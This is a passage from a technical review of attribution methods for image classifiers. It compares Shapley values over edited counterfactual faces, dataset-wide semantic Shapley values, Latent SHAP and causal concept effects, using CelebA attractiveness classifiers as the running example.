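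The paper is also unclear about which latent vector the shift predictor changes. The text describes editing in StyleGAN2's intermediate space, but the algorithm passes the normally distributed starting vectors directly to the shift predictor. The same γ permits different amounts of change in the two spaces.

Both papers describe the shift predictor as approximating the whole distribution of latent vectors with the requested attributes. However, it is an ordinary network, so it returns one vector for each face and request. Many different faces could count as a balder version of the same man, but the classifier is given only one, so any peculiarity of that image affects the attributions. Averaging over several versions would reduce this effect but require more images.

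### The game

The players are the five attributes: youth, heavy make-up, blond hair, baldness and maleness. Before computing anything, the user chooses a direction for each, up or down. For a coalition S, let a(S) be the request that has the chosen +1 or −1 for every attribute in S and 0 for the others. The value function is then

$$v(S)=f\bigl(G(M(z,a(S)))\bigr)$$

The empty coalition is the original image, and the full coalition is the counterfactual image in which every attribute has changed. A coalition such as "bald and male" is the original face with only those two changes. Because each coalition has its own complete image, Lahiri and colleagues do not have to define a face without a hair colour.

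With five players there are 32 images to generate and score. Each attribute can join 16 coalitions of the other four, and the Shapley value weights its 16 effects as follows:

| Other attributes already changed | Number of faces | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1/5 |
| One | 4 | 1/20 |
| Two | 6 | 1/30 |
| Three | 4 | 1/20 |
| All four | 1 | 1/5 |

Together, the effect on the original face and the effect on a face with every other attribute already changed receive 40% of the weight. The other 60% goes to the effects on faces with only some of the other attributes changed.

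A sixth attribute doubles the number of images to 64, and using all 39 CelebA labels other than attractiveness would take about 550 billion.

The game starts from the original face, so each attribution describes the effect of a change to that face. A positive number beside a decrease in baldness means that the decrease raised the score. Reversing every sign explains why the original scored higher or lower than its counterpart. Starting from the counterpart and restoring the attributes one at a time gives the same reversed values, provided the same 32 images are used, because the weights in the table are symmetrical.

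What is being explained also depends on whether each attribute is raised or lowered. Five attributes that can each go up or down give every face 32 possible counterparts, and each counterpart defines its own game. Ageing may lower a man's score more if he keeps his hair than if he also loses it. Covering all 32 games for one face would take 243 images, since each attribute can rise, fall or stay the same.

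### Results for the "attractive" classifier

Lahiri and colleagues draw random faces from StyleGAN2 and publish four of them with their edited counterparts. In the table, an arrow shows whether an edit increases or decreases an attribute, and the number beside it is the attribution. The scores for all four pairs appear in Lahiri's thesis.

| Pair | Young | Heavy make-up | Blond hair | Bald | Male | Sum | Score | Change |
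|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ↓ −0.28 | ↓ −0.02 | ↓ −0.03 | ↑ −0.34 | ↑ +0.07 | −0.60 | 0.73 to 0.12 | −0.61 |
| 2 | ↓ −0.20 | ↓ −0.07 | ↓ −0.03 | ↑ −0.23 | ↓ −0.04 | −0.57 | 0.61 to 0.01 | −0.60 |
| 3 | ↑ +0.23 | ↑ +0.37 | ↑ +0.15 | ↓ +0.10 | ↑ −0.05 | +0.80 | 0.07 to 0.87 | +0.80 |
| 4 | ↑ +0.16 | ↑ +0.18 | ↑ +0.13 | ↓ +0.23 | ↓ +0.09 | +0.79 | 0.13 to 0.94 | +0.81 |

In pair 1, the score falls by 0.61. Added baldness accounts for 0.34 of the fall and lost youth for 0.28, while added maleness offsets 0.07. Hair colour and make-up contribute little in this pair, but make-up has the largest share in pair 3, at 0.37, and comes second to baldness in pair 4.

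The attributions should add up to the change in score, and they nearly do. Rounding to two decimals can shift each printed number by up to 0.005. Each row has five attributions and two scores, so rounding can cause a gap of at most 0.03, which is the gap in pair 2. A gap that large would require almost the maximum error in all seven numbers, with every error widening the gap. Random rounding would produce this in about one row in 23,000.

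A more likely cause is that the researchers cut off the later digits instead of rounding. All five attributions in pair 2 are negative, so dropping those digits would make the sum fall short by about 0.025 on average, and the other gaps are in the same direction or zero. A request for no change may also return a face that differs slightly from the original, which would make the shares add up to a slightly different total.

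It is slightly unclear which scores belong to which row, because a poster by Lahiri and colleagues shows only three pairs and numbers the face that goes from 0.13 to 0.94 as the third. If that face belongs with the third row of attributions, the comparison there is 0.80 against 0.81 and the fourth row becomes 0.79 against 0.80, but the numbers fit under either assignment.

Attributions are harder to compare between rows because a request of +1 means more of an attribute without specifying how much. If the first two faces wore little make-up, removing it could not change their scores much, whereas the other two may have gained a lot of it. Lahiri and colleagues do not report how much the attribute classifier's outputs changed, so a reader cannot separate the size of each edit from the target classifier's sensitivity to it.

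The scale of the score also matters. The first two faces lose almost the same amount, 0.61 and 0.60, but if these scores are probabilities, the losses in log-odds are about 3.0 and 5.0. The second is larger because that face's score falls from 0.61 to 0.01, and log-odds change quickly near 0. A probability near 0 or 1 can't move much closer to that limit, so an edit's effect on it depends heavily on which other edits came first.

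### The changing sign of maleness

Maleness is the only attribute whose influence changes direction between pairs. Increasing it raises the score in pair 1 and decreasing it lowers the score in pair 2, but this relationship is reversed in pairs 3 and 4.

The other edits may explain this. In the first two pairs, they make the face older, balder, less blond and less made up. In the last two, they do the reverse. If baldness lowers the classifier's score more in a face that looks female, making the face more male reduces that drop. The Shapley value for maleness includes part of this effect, even if maleness alone would lower the score.

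An invented example shows how this can happen in a game with just these two attributes. Suppose the original face scores 0.73. It scores 0.63 if only maleness rises, 0.20 if only baldness rises and 0.44 if both do. Raising maleness therefore lowers the original face's score by 0.10 but increases the bald face's score by 0.24. The average is +0.07, the same figure as in pair 1, and a reader could wrongly conclude from it that making the original face more male, with nothing else changed, would increase its score.

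Causes other than interactions are also possible. The four originals show different people, and the classifier may respond differently to each. Editing maleness may also alter something else in the picture. The attributions for maleness are small, between 0.04 and 0.09 in size, and four pairs are too few to establish a pattern. Publishing all 32 scores for each pair would settle whether interactions are responsible, because they would show the effect of maleness with and without each of the other edits.

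Another solution is to report interactions separately, as *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) does for classifiers that take both an image and a text. It treats the image and the text as two players and constructs altered versions of them with diffusion models. An image diffusion model is trained to remove noise from pictures, so adding noise to a picture and then removing it with the model gives a changed version. A mask can protect the parts that should stay the same.

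The paper divides the score with the Shapley–Taylor index, which for two players gives the effect of each alone and the effect of their interaction. In the invented example, these are −0.10 for maleness, −0.53 for baldness and +0.34 for the interaction. The Shapley value splits the 0.34 equally between the two players, so maleness gets a positive share even though its effect alone is negative.

For five attributes, a complete breakdown has 31 such numbers, including 10 for pairs. They require no further images, because the 32 scores already determine them. A reader would probably not want all 31, but the largest interactions would show where the five shares are misleading.

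### What the experiments leave untested

The published evidence consists of the four pairs above. Lahiri and colleagues do not say how they selected them from the random faces. Apart from the changes to maleness, the edits they chose all push the classifier towards the opposite decision, lowering the two higher attractiveness scores and raising the two lower ones. The examples therefore show that the pipeline can produce large changes and divide them among the attributes, but not how it performs on a typical face.

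The researchers also report no accuracy for either classifier, no quantitative comparison with other explanation methods and no measure of error. The companion study used 200 generated faces and added a sixth attribute, the moustache. Its necessity and sufficiency scores measure how often changing an attribute flips a decision. The study compared these scores with the known weights of a simple model but did not test the Shapley attributions.

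A similar test could easily check the attributions. The simple model was a logistic regression, whose log-odds are a weighted sum of the attribute classifier's outputs. If each edit changed only its own attribute, each Shapley value on the log-odds scale should equal the attribute's weight multiplied by the change in the classifier's output for that attribute. Any disagreement would reveal a fault in the edits, because we would know exactly how the target model works.

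There is also no user study, which matters more here than it would for a purely technical method because the argument for contrast is that people understand comparisons better. Researchers could test this by giving one group attributions relative to an average and another group a pair of faces with attributions, then asking both to predict the classifier's decision on new images. People shown the pair might do worse if they notice a striking difference between the faces that is not among the five attributes.

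All the experiments use generated faces. With a real photograph, the latent vector may reproduce the picture only approximately, which can change the classifier's score before any edit. In an experiment by Goldwasser and Hooker on handwritten digits, the classifier gave an image of a 6 a probability of 0.15 of being a 6. The reconstruction from its latent vector scored 0.27 and the final edited version scored 0.70, so more than a fifth of the total rise came from the reconstruction. Their digit generator was simple, and StyleGAN2 may reproduce faces better, but anyone applying the pipeline to photographs would have to report the change caused by reconstruction separately.

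### Later work on edited counterparts

Later researchers have developed several of the pipeline's ideas, but nobody seems to have published an independent test of the pipeline itself. Lahiri's thesis reprints the 2022 experiments without adding faces or measurements.

Goldwasser and Hooker reverse the order of the work. Lahiri and colleagues specify the attribute changes and then see what happens to the score. Goldwasser and Hooker specify the score and then see which attributes have changed. They move the latent vector in small steps, each in the direction that raises the target classifier's score fastest, until the score reaches a chosen value. An attribute model g then gives each attribute a the number

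$$\phi_a(x,x')=\frac{g_a(x')-g_a(x)}{\operatorname{diam}(Y_a)}$$

where x is the original image, x′ is the edited one and the divisor is the range of values the attribute can take, which is 1 for a yes-or-no label. If the predicted probability of make-up rises from 0.1 to 0.8, make-up receives 0.7.

This number measures how much the attribute changed, not how much the change contributed to the score. Make-up would still receive 0.7 if the target classifier ignored it and it had only appeared alongside something else. The numbers also need not add up to the change in score. But the method can handle long lists of attributes, because it needs only one comparison per attribute instead of an image for every coalition. The search finds the direction of change by itself, although it requires access to the target classifier's internal gradients.

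Goldwasser and Hooker believe they are the first to describe image counterfactuals with feature importance scores, although the 2022 pipeline had already attached a different kind of attribution to edited faces. The two approaches would work well together because the table of results above lacks the change in each attribute's output. If make-up's share is small, a small change in its output would suggest that the edit barely altered the make-up, while a large change would suggest that the classifier barely responded to it.

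Other researchers have replaced the generator. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) uses text-to-image diffusion models, which can edit images from a written description. It criticises some earlier diffusion-based studies for concentrating on changes to a single attribute. The 2022 pipeline did not have this limitation, since 26 of its 32 coalitions change at least two attributes.

*Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property* (Penzel, 2026) addresses the size of an edit by using an image-editing model to change one property of an input gradually. A series of such images can show whether a score changes steadily or jumps at some point, which a single attribution of +1 cannot show. Two faces with the same attribution for baldness could differ completely in how their scores changed.

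Lahiri's thesis extends the idea of contrast to tabular data, where the second case can be another real person. For a target person t and a reference person r, it defines the value of a coalition as

$$v(S;t,r)=v(S\leftarrow t)-v(S\leftarrow r)$$

In the first term the features in S take t's values, and in the second they take r's. The shares add up to the difference between the two predictions, which answers the loan applicant's question directly. The thesis then uses causal models to distinguish a feature's direct effects from those that pass through other features.

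Two photographs of different people would be much harder to compare in this way. They differ in pose, lighting, background and many details of the face. All of these may affect the score, but five attributes would have to account for the whole change. Generating the second face is meant to remove those other differences.

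## The case for comparing with the whole dataset

Comparing a face with one edited counterpart shows why the two receive different scores, but not why the first scores higher or lower than most faces. Suppose a classifier responds strongly to youth and gives a young face a high score. If nearly every face in the dataset is young, youth does little to explain why this one scores higher than most. In an explanation relative to the whole dataset, an attribute therefore receives little credit when most other images share it.

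### The argument for a typical reference

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, also start from the idea that human explanations are contrastive, but they hold that people compare an outcome with one or more normal outcomes. A dataset supplies these normal cases without anyone having to decide which attributes of the image to raise or lower.

Lahiri and colleagues object that an average score may not belong to any sensible image. Merrick and Taly weaken this objection by showing that attributions relative to an average break down into ordinary comparisons between two cases:

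$$\phi_i(x,\mathcal D)=\mathbb E_{r\sim\mathcal D}\bigl[\phi_i(x,r)\bigr]$$

Here φᵢ(x, r) is feature i's share when r is the only reference, and 𝒟 is the distribution of references. The equation follows from the linearity axiom, since the game with many references is the average of the games with one reference each. An explanation relative to a dataset therefore summarises many comparisons with real cases, and it doesn't require any face to have the average score.

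However, the average can hide large individual attributions. Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in a certain hour. The hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3 rentals, yet it had the largest attribution in more than 60% of the individual comparisons. It raised the prediction relative to some hours and lowered it relative to others, and these effects nearly cancelled out. Merrick and Taly recommend checking the spread of the attributions before relying on the mean.

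The average also depends on which references a program samples. The 95% confidence interval for the hour's attribution was −36 to 15 with 100 references and 0.0 to 5.1 with the full test set. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ran SHAP, a widely used method for estimating Shapley values, with samples of 100 references. For one applicant whom a credit model confidently rejected, two runs had none of their three most important features in common. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that larger samples gave more stable attributions and recommends using as many references as possible. For image attributes, each additional reference requires generating and scoring more images.

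The whole dataset is not always the relevant group for comparison. Merrick and Taly give the example of a student who asks why an essay received a B+. Essays with the next higher grade are a better reference for that student than all essays. They also explained why a model had given a rejected loan applicant a default risk of 0.28. Compared with all applicants, the applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received an attribution of 0.00. Compared with accepted applicants, they received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest attribution in both cases.

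### Semantic Shapley values

De Mijolla and colleagues apply a dataset-wide reference to features that people can name, and call the results semantic Shapley values. With z(x) for the list of features of an image x, and G for the decoder that turns such a list back into an image, the value function is

$$v(S)=\mathbb E_{x'}\Bigl[f\bigl(G\bigl(z_S(x),\,z_{\bar S}(x')\bigr)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The features in S keep their values from x, and the remaining features, S̄, take theirs from a random image x′ in the dataset. The features are combined before decoding, so the classifier receives one complete image instead of a patchwork of two photographs.

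To estimate the Shapley value of age, for example, a program can draw a random image and a random order of the features. It makes a list of feature values, taking those before age in the order from the explained image and those after age from the random one. It then decodes the list twice, once with each image's value for age, and records the difference in score. The average difference over many draws approaches the Shapley value.

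For CelebA, de Mijolla and colleagues used 5,000 samples. If the score differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, their average over 5,000 samples has a standard error of about 0.003. This accounts only for random sampling, not for faults in the decoded images.

When S contains every feature, the classifier scores the decoded version of x rather than x itself. The attributions therefore add up to the difference between that score and the average score of decoded images.

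The researchers also combine explanations of single images into a global one. For each labelled image, they take the attributions for the correct label and average them over the dataset. These global values add up to

$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\bigl[f_y(x)\bigr]-\mathbb E_{x'}\mathbb E_{y}\bigl[f_y(x')\bigr]$$

The average on the left is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The average on the right is the same probability when images and labels are paired at random. A feature's global value is its share of the classifier's accuracy beyond what the balance of the labels would give. An attribute that sways many decisions but causes as many errors as correct answers can have a global value close to zero, so a low value does not prove that the classifier ignores the attribute.

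### Frequencies, latent features and edited attributes

The same value function works with different kinds of features. De Mijolla and colleagues use three kinds, which differ in how accurately they can rebuild an image and in how much control the user has over the list of features.

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad shapes to fine detail. It is exactly reversible, so decoding adds no errors. The researchers used it to compare two classifiers of small photographs, one of which had learned to withstand tiny adversarial changes to the pixels. The ordinary classifier relied on high frequencies, which people can hardly see, and the robust one relied mainly on low frequencies. When an adversarial change made the ordinary classifier mistake a horse for a ship, the researchers used the attributions to trace the error to the high frequencies. For larger photographs,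 they grouped the 224 by 224 frequencies into bands, which reduced the number of players from more than 50,000 to 25.

Disentangled representations come closer to everyday concepts. A variational autoencoder has an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the image from them. Researchers can train one so that each number controls a single property, such as size or position. Training without labels finds such properties, but a person must then look at what each number changes and name it.

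Image-to-image translation starts from labelled attributes instead. De Mijolla and colleagues use STGAN, a network that takes a photograph and a set of desired attributes and returns an edited photograph. To calculate v(S), they replace the attributes outside S with those of a random image.

Editing only the labelled attributes would leave a gap in the calculation, because even after all of them have changed, the picture still shows the original person, pose and background, and its average score may differ from the dataset's average. The researchers therefore add a player called "unlabelled" for everything the annotations leave out. If this player is in the coalition, STGAN edits the photograph being explained. If it is absent, STGAN takes another photograph from the dataset and gives it the attributes the coalition requires.

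In practice, the value of this player is the image's position in the dataset. Its attribution shows how much of the prediction the named attributes do not explain, but not whether lighting, facial shape or something else is responsible. It can also include the effects of errors, such as when STGAN fails to give the other person the intended hair colour.

### Checks against a known rule

De Mijolla and colleagues tested the method on dSprites, a set of artificial images of white shapes whose type, scale, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position are known. In place of a trained classifier, they used a rule that counts the white pixels in the top half of an image and assigns the image to one of six classes based on the count. They took a public autoencoder trained without labels and rotated its latent numbers so that two of them matched horizontal and vertical movement.

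The global values were largest for vertical position and scale, as the rule requires, and small for the other three properties. For a large shape in the bottom half, vertical position was the main reason the classifier assigned the lowest class. Scale received a negative value because large shapes usually have more pixels in the top half. A pixel map could not separate a shape's size from its outline. The test checks whether the right properties receive credit, but not whether their shares are accurate.

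A test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, used a rule that detects whether a digit has a hole. Digit value received the most credit, which makes sense because 0, 6, 8 and 9 almost always have a hole and 1, 3, 5 and 7 almost never do. Writing style and stroke thickness also received credit. A 4 can be written open or closed at the top, and a thick stroke can fill a hole.

Here the autoencoder did not fully separate the properties. Changing stroke thickness also changed the size of the hole, and changing the writing style could turn a 7 into a 9. De Mijolla and colleagues acknowledge that this can slightly corrupt the explanation. Some of the credit given to thickness may belong to hole size, and some given to style may belong to the digit. We can see the problem here because we know the rule, which we don't for a trained classifier.

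### Results on CelebA

For CelebA, de Mijolla and colleagues explained the "attractive" classifier for which pixel maps had disagreed. Its accuracy is 78.7%, while pairing images with labels at random would give about 50%, because the labels are almost evenly split. If all its predicted probabilities were 0 or 1, the global values would add up to the difference, about 0.29.

Gender had the largest global value, and age, eyeglasses and blond hair also mattered. The researchers attribute the result for gender to bias in the data, where women are more than twice as likely as men to be labeled "attractive". The global values measure shares of accuracy, so gender's large value means that using gender helps the classifier reproduce these labels, whether or not doing so is fair.

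They also explained the prediction that one young man was unattractive. Being male supported this prediction, while being young counted against it. Hair colour, smile and eyebrows also contributed. For another man, whom the classifier considered attractive, the "unlabelled" player received a large part of the credit, so the named attributes left much of that prediction unexplained.

As a check, the researchers changed one attribute at a time and looked at the classifier's output. The output changed strongly for attributes with large attributions and hardly at all for those with small ones. The edits that made the first man look older or younger were barely visible but still changed the score considerably. They conclude that the classifier uses this pattern. However, the check relies on the same STGAN edits as the explanation, so it confirms that these edits affect the classifier but not that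 they change only age.

A classifier for "mouth slightly open" provides a more independent check because the correct answer is obvious. The method gave most of the credit to the attribute of the same name, which shows that it can find a single, easily visible cause. Attractiveness, however, depends on many attributes that tend to occur together.

### Averaging over images with the same attributes

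Semantic Shapley values explain the score of a particular image. Taylor-Melanson, Sadeghi and Matwin (2024), in *Causal Generative Explainers Using Counterfactual Inference*, instead ask how a classifier responds to a set of attribute values, whichever image has them. Their generator G takes a list of attributes a and a random latent vector z, which determines everything else. They define the attribute function

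$$\hat f(a)=\mathbb E_z\bigl[f(G(z,a))\bigr]\approx\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}f(G(z_j,a))$$

and set m to 4. For each list of attributes, the program generates four images, runs the target classifier on them and averages the results. The function then behaves like a model whose inputs are the attributes themselves, so ordinary SHAP software can explain it.

Two handwritten 4s with the same thickness, brightness and slant receive the same attributions, even if one has a nearly closed top and the classifier almost mistakes it for a 9. The attributions add up to the difference between f̂(a) and its average, and f̂(a) may be far from the classifier's score for either digit. The method is therefore suitable for studying how thickness generally affects recognition, but it cannot explain what went wrong with one unusual digit.

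Taylor-Melanson and colleagues tested the method on Morpho-MNIST, a version of the MNIST digits in which researchers control thickness, intensity and slant. They averaged the absolute attributions over the ten possible digits, then took the median over the test images of each digit. Slant and thickness had more influence than intensity. Two kinds of generator, a variational autoencoder and a BiGAN (a generator trained together with an encoder), produced attributions of different sizes but ranked the attributes similarly.

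Edited images of digits support this ranking. In one series, changing the intensity did not affect the classifier's scores, while a strong slant nearly made it mistake an 8 for a 5. Thickness also influences intensity in this dataset, so some of the effect of thickness may come from making digits brighter. The attribute function sets both attributes directly, so it does not separate this indirect effect from the direct effect of thickness.

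An average over four images is imprecise. If the score has a standard deviation of 0.2 across writing styles, the average has a standard error of 0.1. If the program draws new latent vectors each time, even an attribute with no influence will seem to change the score. Taking absolute values stops these errors from cancelling out and can give such an attribute a positive importance. Reusing the same four vectors would prevent this, but the explanation would then depend on four particular writing styles.

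### Estimating scores without editing images

A generator or translation network must exist before anyone can use the methods above. Bitton, Malach and colleagues (2022), in *Latent SHAP*, consider this impractical for many problems because a short list of attributes does not contain enough information to rebuild an image. Their method needs only an attribute classifier h, which maps an image to its attributes and never has to work in reverse. It estimates the missing scores from examples with similar attributes, in eight steps:

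1. Draw a background set of images.
2. Use h to obtain the attributes of each image.
3. Form coalitions in two ways. Copy some input values from the explained image into the background images, and separately copy some of its attributes into their lists of attributes.
4. Run h and the target classifier f on the mixed images, which gives a collection of examples with known attributes and scores.
5. Measure how close each mixed list of attributes is to the attributes of every example in this collection.
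6. Estimate the score for each mixed list as a weighted average of the examples' scores, with more weight on closer examples.
7. Average the estimates for each coalition of attributes over the background set.
8. Fit a linear model to these coalition values. Its coefficients are the attributions.

For images, the input values in step 3 are pixels, so the mixed images combine parts of two photographs. Both classifiers may respond to these images in unfamiliar ways. No step changes a person's age or hair colour in a picture.

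If example j has attributes aⱼ and score f(xⱼ), the estimate in step 6 is

$$\hat y(a)=\frac{\sum_j e^{\pi(a,a_j)}f(x_j)}{\sum_j e^{\pi(a,a_j)}},\qquad \pi(a,a_j)=e^{-d(a,a_j)^2/\sigma^2}$$

where d is a distance and σ determines how quickly closeness falls with distance. As printed, this formula hardly favours close examples. Since π lies between 0 and 1, the largest weight can be at most 2.72 times the smallest. Suppose one example matches perfectly and scores 0.90, while 100 very different examples score 0.40. The estimate is 0.41, even though the perfect match scored 0.90. The software may scale the weights differently, but with this formula the attributions would be much too small.

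### How well the estimates work

Bitton and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with eight correlated features. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether the sum of the first four was greater than the sum of the last four, which it did with 98.2% accuracy. They then described the data with principal components, which are reversible combinations of the original features, so they could calculate reference attributions by converting each coalition back to the original features and running the classifier.

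With 200 background examples, the estimated and reference attributions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 over 500 test cases, where 1 means that the two lists of attributions have the same proportions. Adding noise of up to about 15% of each component's standard deviation lowered the similarity to between 0.90 and 0.78 with background sets larger than 100. More noise lowered it further, though larger background sets slowed the decline. Computing attributions for the original features and then converting them into components worked very poorly.

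Cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the attributions, so it would not show whether the estimates were all ten times too small. A value of 0.93 is also compatible with substantial errors. If the correct attributions are 1 for one feature and 0 for another, estimates of 1 and 0.4 have a cosine similarity of 0.93, even though the irrelevant feature receives 40% as much credit as the relevant one.

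The artificial test is also easier than the intended use, because the principal components preserve all the information in the original data, whereas attribute labels discard most of an image. For CelebA, Bitton and colleagues trained one network to predict attractiveness and another to predict the other 39 attributes. The attribute network's F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed cases, was 82.7%. These errors can't be compared directly with the noise in the artificial test.

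The CelebA explanations generally gave small negative attributions to many attributes when a face counted as unattractive, and large positive ones to a few when it counted as attractive. The attributions also depended on the size of the background set. For one face, "high cheekbones" was the seventh most important attribute with 50 background images, with an attribution of −0.04. With 150 images, its attribution moved towards zero and it dropped out of the top nine. Bitton and colleagues advise choosing the size carefully. A larger set should be more representative, but without correct attributions to compare against, we can't tell how accurate even the estimate with 150 images is.

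### Credit for attributes that accompany the cause

Estimating scores from neighbours can credit an attribute that has no effect on the classifier. Suppose a classifier ignores earrings and gives 0.90 to every face with heavy make-up and 0.30 to every other face. Make-up and earrings usually occur together in a collection of 100 faces. We estimate a score by giving each example full weight if both attributes match, half if one matches and a quarter if neither does.

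| Attributes | Faces in collection | Actual score | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Earrings only | 5 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Make-up only | 5 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Both | 45 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

Few faces have earrings without make-up, so the estimated score for this combination also uses faces with both, whose make-up raises it. Relative to a face with neither attribute, the Shapley values for a face with both should be 0.60 for make-up and 0 for earrings, but the estimated scores give 0.19 and 0.14. The weights in this estimate are already more selective than the formula printed in Latent SHAP allows.

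More data and stricter weights would solve this problem if the list included every relevant attribute, but they would not help if the classifier responded to something the list omits. For example, if it responds to professional retouching, and retouched faces often have earrings, then earrings can appear influential even when the faces being compared match on all 39 attributes. An accurate edit that added only earrings would leave the score unchanged.

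A similar error occurs when the value function averages over cases that share the known features. In Merrick and Taly's example, a model recommends all male applicants for a job as a mover and ignores whether they can lift heavy objects. Every good lifter in the data is male, so knowing that an applicant lifts well raises the expected score from 0.90 to 1. Lifting and being male therefore each receive 0.05, although the model uses only sex. If absent features instead take their values from random applicants, being male receives 0.10 and lifting receives 0.

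Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression. The model used only three of its ten input features, but averaging over patients with matching values gave each of the other seven some credit.

Credit based on correlation alone is sometimes useful. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right value function depends on the application, and compare credit risk with biological discovery. A biologist may want to find every feature that carries information about an outcome, including those the model doesn't use. But someone checking whether a classifier uses gender needs to know what affects its output, and credit based only on correlation would be misleading.

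Bitton and colleagues' global check on CelebA cannot detect this error. They found that their attributions agreed with the correlations between each attribute and the "attractive" label. For example, heavy make-up was associated with higher scores and being male with lower ones. But a method that gives credit to every attribute correlated with attractiveness would also pass. A stronger test would use a classifier with a known rule, such as the simple models that de Mijolla and colleagues explained, and check whether correlated but unused attributes receive zero attribution.

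### One face, several references

An explanation relative to a dataset can change when the dataset changes. *VARSHAP* (2025) reports an artificial medical example in which the relationship between two features and the outcome changed for one group of patients. SHAP's attributions for a patient far from that group also changed, and one went from positive to negative. The models were trained separately on the two datasets, so part of the difference may come from the models.

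The choice of reference alone can change an explanation substantially, as the earlier example with blond hair and heavy make-up shows. The classifier gives 0.20 to a face with neither attribute, 0.50 with blond hair only, 0.30 with make-up only and 0.90 with both. We now explain the face that has both, first relative to single faces and then relative to two invented datasets.

In dataset 1, 40% of faces have neither blond hair nor make-up, 10% have only blond hair, 40% have only make-up and 10% have both. In dataset 2, the corresponding figures are 20%, 60%, 10% and 10%.

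| Reference | Reference score | Blond hair | Heavy make-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face with neither | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Face with blond hair only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Face with make-up only | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Dataset 1 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Dataset 2 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.44 |

The values for the datasets are weighted averages of those for single faces. In dataset 1, the value of blond hair is 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.42. The sum has only two terms because the value is zero in comparisons with faces that are also blond. Blond hair has three times the value of make-up in dataset 1, where blond hair is rare, but only about half the value of make-up in dataset 2, where it is common.

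All five rows describe the same face and the same classifier. If a company switched its reference from dataset 1 to dataset 2, the main reason in its explanation would change from blond hair to make-up, even though the score stayed the same. Attributions relative to CelebA likewise compare a person with celebrities, and using passport photographs instead could change the attributes' order of importance.

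## The case for measuring causal effects instead of shares

The Shapley value of an attribute depends on the reference and always averages over many combinations of edits. Someone who wants to know whether a classifier would still classify her as young if her hair were grey needs the result of one particular change. Several research groups therefore measure causal effects. They change an attribute, work out what else would change with it, and compare the classifier's output before and after.

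### Equal shares, opposite effects

Suppose one classifier labels a face "old" if it has grey hair or glasses, and another does so only if it has both. Each outputs 1 for "old" and 0 otherwise. We explain each classifier's output for a face with grey hair and glasses by comparing it with the output for the same face with neither.

| | Either is enough | Both are required |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither | 0 | 0 |
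| Score with only one of them | 1 | 0 |
| Score with both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Fall in score when one is removed | 0 | 1 |

Both classifiers have the same Shapley values, but removing the glasses has no effect on the first and reverses the decision of the second.

The shares are useful for dividing up a whole difference in score. They show that grey hair and glasses are both involved and matter equally. The causal effects are useful to anyone considering a specific change, such as an applicant who wants a different decision or an auditor checking whether skin colour alters the result.

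Effects can also mislead. Removing either attribute alone doesn't change the first classifier's score, so a reader might conclude that the classifier ignores both. Removing both lowers the score from 1 to 0, but finding this effect requires testing them together.

### Interventions on a causal graph

Parafita and Vitrià (2019), in *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, argue that reliable explanations need a causal model, because changing one attribute can change others. In such a model, each attribute Xᵢ follows from its direct causes Paᵢ and a noise term Eᵢ, which stands for everything the model leaves out:

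$$X_i=f_i(\mathrm{Pa}_i,E_i)$$

An intervention, written do(Xᵢ = x), replaces this equation with the fixed value x. Xᵢ then no longer depends on its causes, but it still influences its effects. If age causes grey hair, making someone older can turn their hair grey, but dyeing their hair grey does not change their age.

To find out what would have happened to one particular person, the computer scientist Judea Pearl uses three steps:

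1. Abduction: infer the noise terms from what we know about the person.
2. Action: set the chosen attribute to its new value.
3. Prediction: recalculate everything the attribute influences, keeping the same noise terms.

Parafita and Vitrià skip the first step, inferring the noise. In their model, a small network for each attribute outputs a probability distribution, and the noise is used only to draw a value from it. The link between a noise term and a value is therefore arbitrary, so keeping the noise could favour some values without justification. They draw new values for everything the changed attribute influences and leave the other attributes unchanged. Taylor-Melanson and colleagues point out that the results are not counterfactuals in the standard causal sense.

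Parafita and Vitrià found no image generator that met their requirements, so they tested the method on 3D Shapes, a set of 480,000 artificial images. The set contains every combination of six properties, so a program could look up the image it needed instead of generating it. They sampled images so that a hidden "type" influenced floor colour, then kept only those of medium brightness. This selection made wall colour correlate with the type, although neither caused the other.

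They then examined why a classifier had assigned one image to the wrong type. For every possible value of each property, they drew 100 counterfactual samples and averaged the classifier's output. Only changing the floor colour corrected the decision. This is one image of a simple scene, but it shows the benefit of intervening, since a method based on correlation could also have attributed the error to the wall.

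### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, measure the effect of an attribute over a whole set of images. For an attribute C that is either present or absent, the causal concept effect is

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C,f)=\mathbb E[f(I)\mid do(C=1)]-\mathbb E[f(I)\mid do(C=0)]$$

where I is an image. Without the do, the formula would compare images that happen to have the attribute with images that happen not to, and those may differ in many other ways.

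Goyal and colleagues illustrate the difference with pictures of coloured bars. A network had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red, but only 10% of the vertical ones were. With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour. Repainting a bar did not change the network's prediction, so the causal concept effect of colour was zero. TCAV looks for a concept's direction in a network's internal activations and records how often moving the activations in that direction raises the score. It gave colour the highest possible importance, 1.0, even though the network ignored colour.

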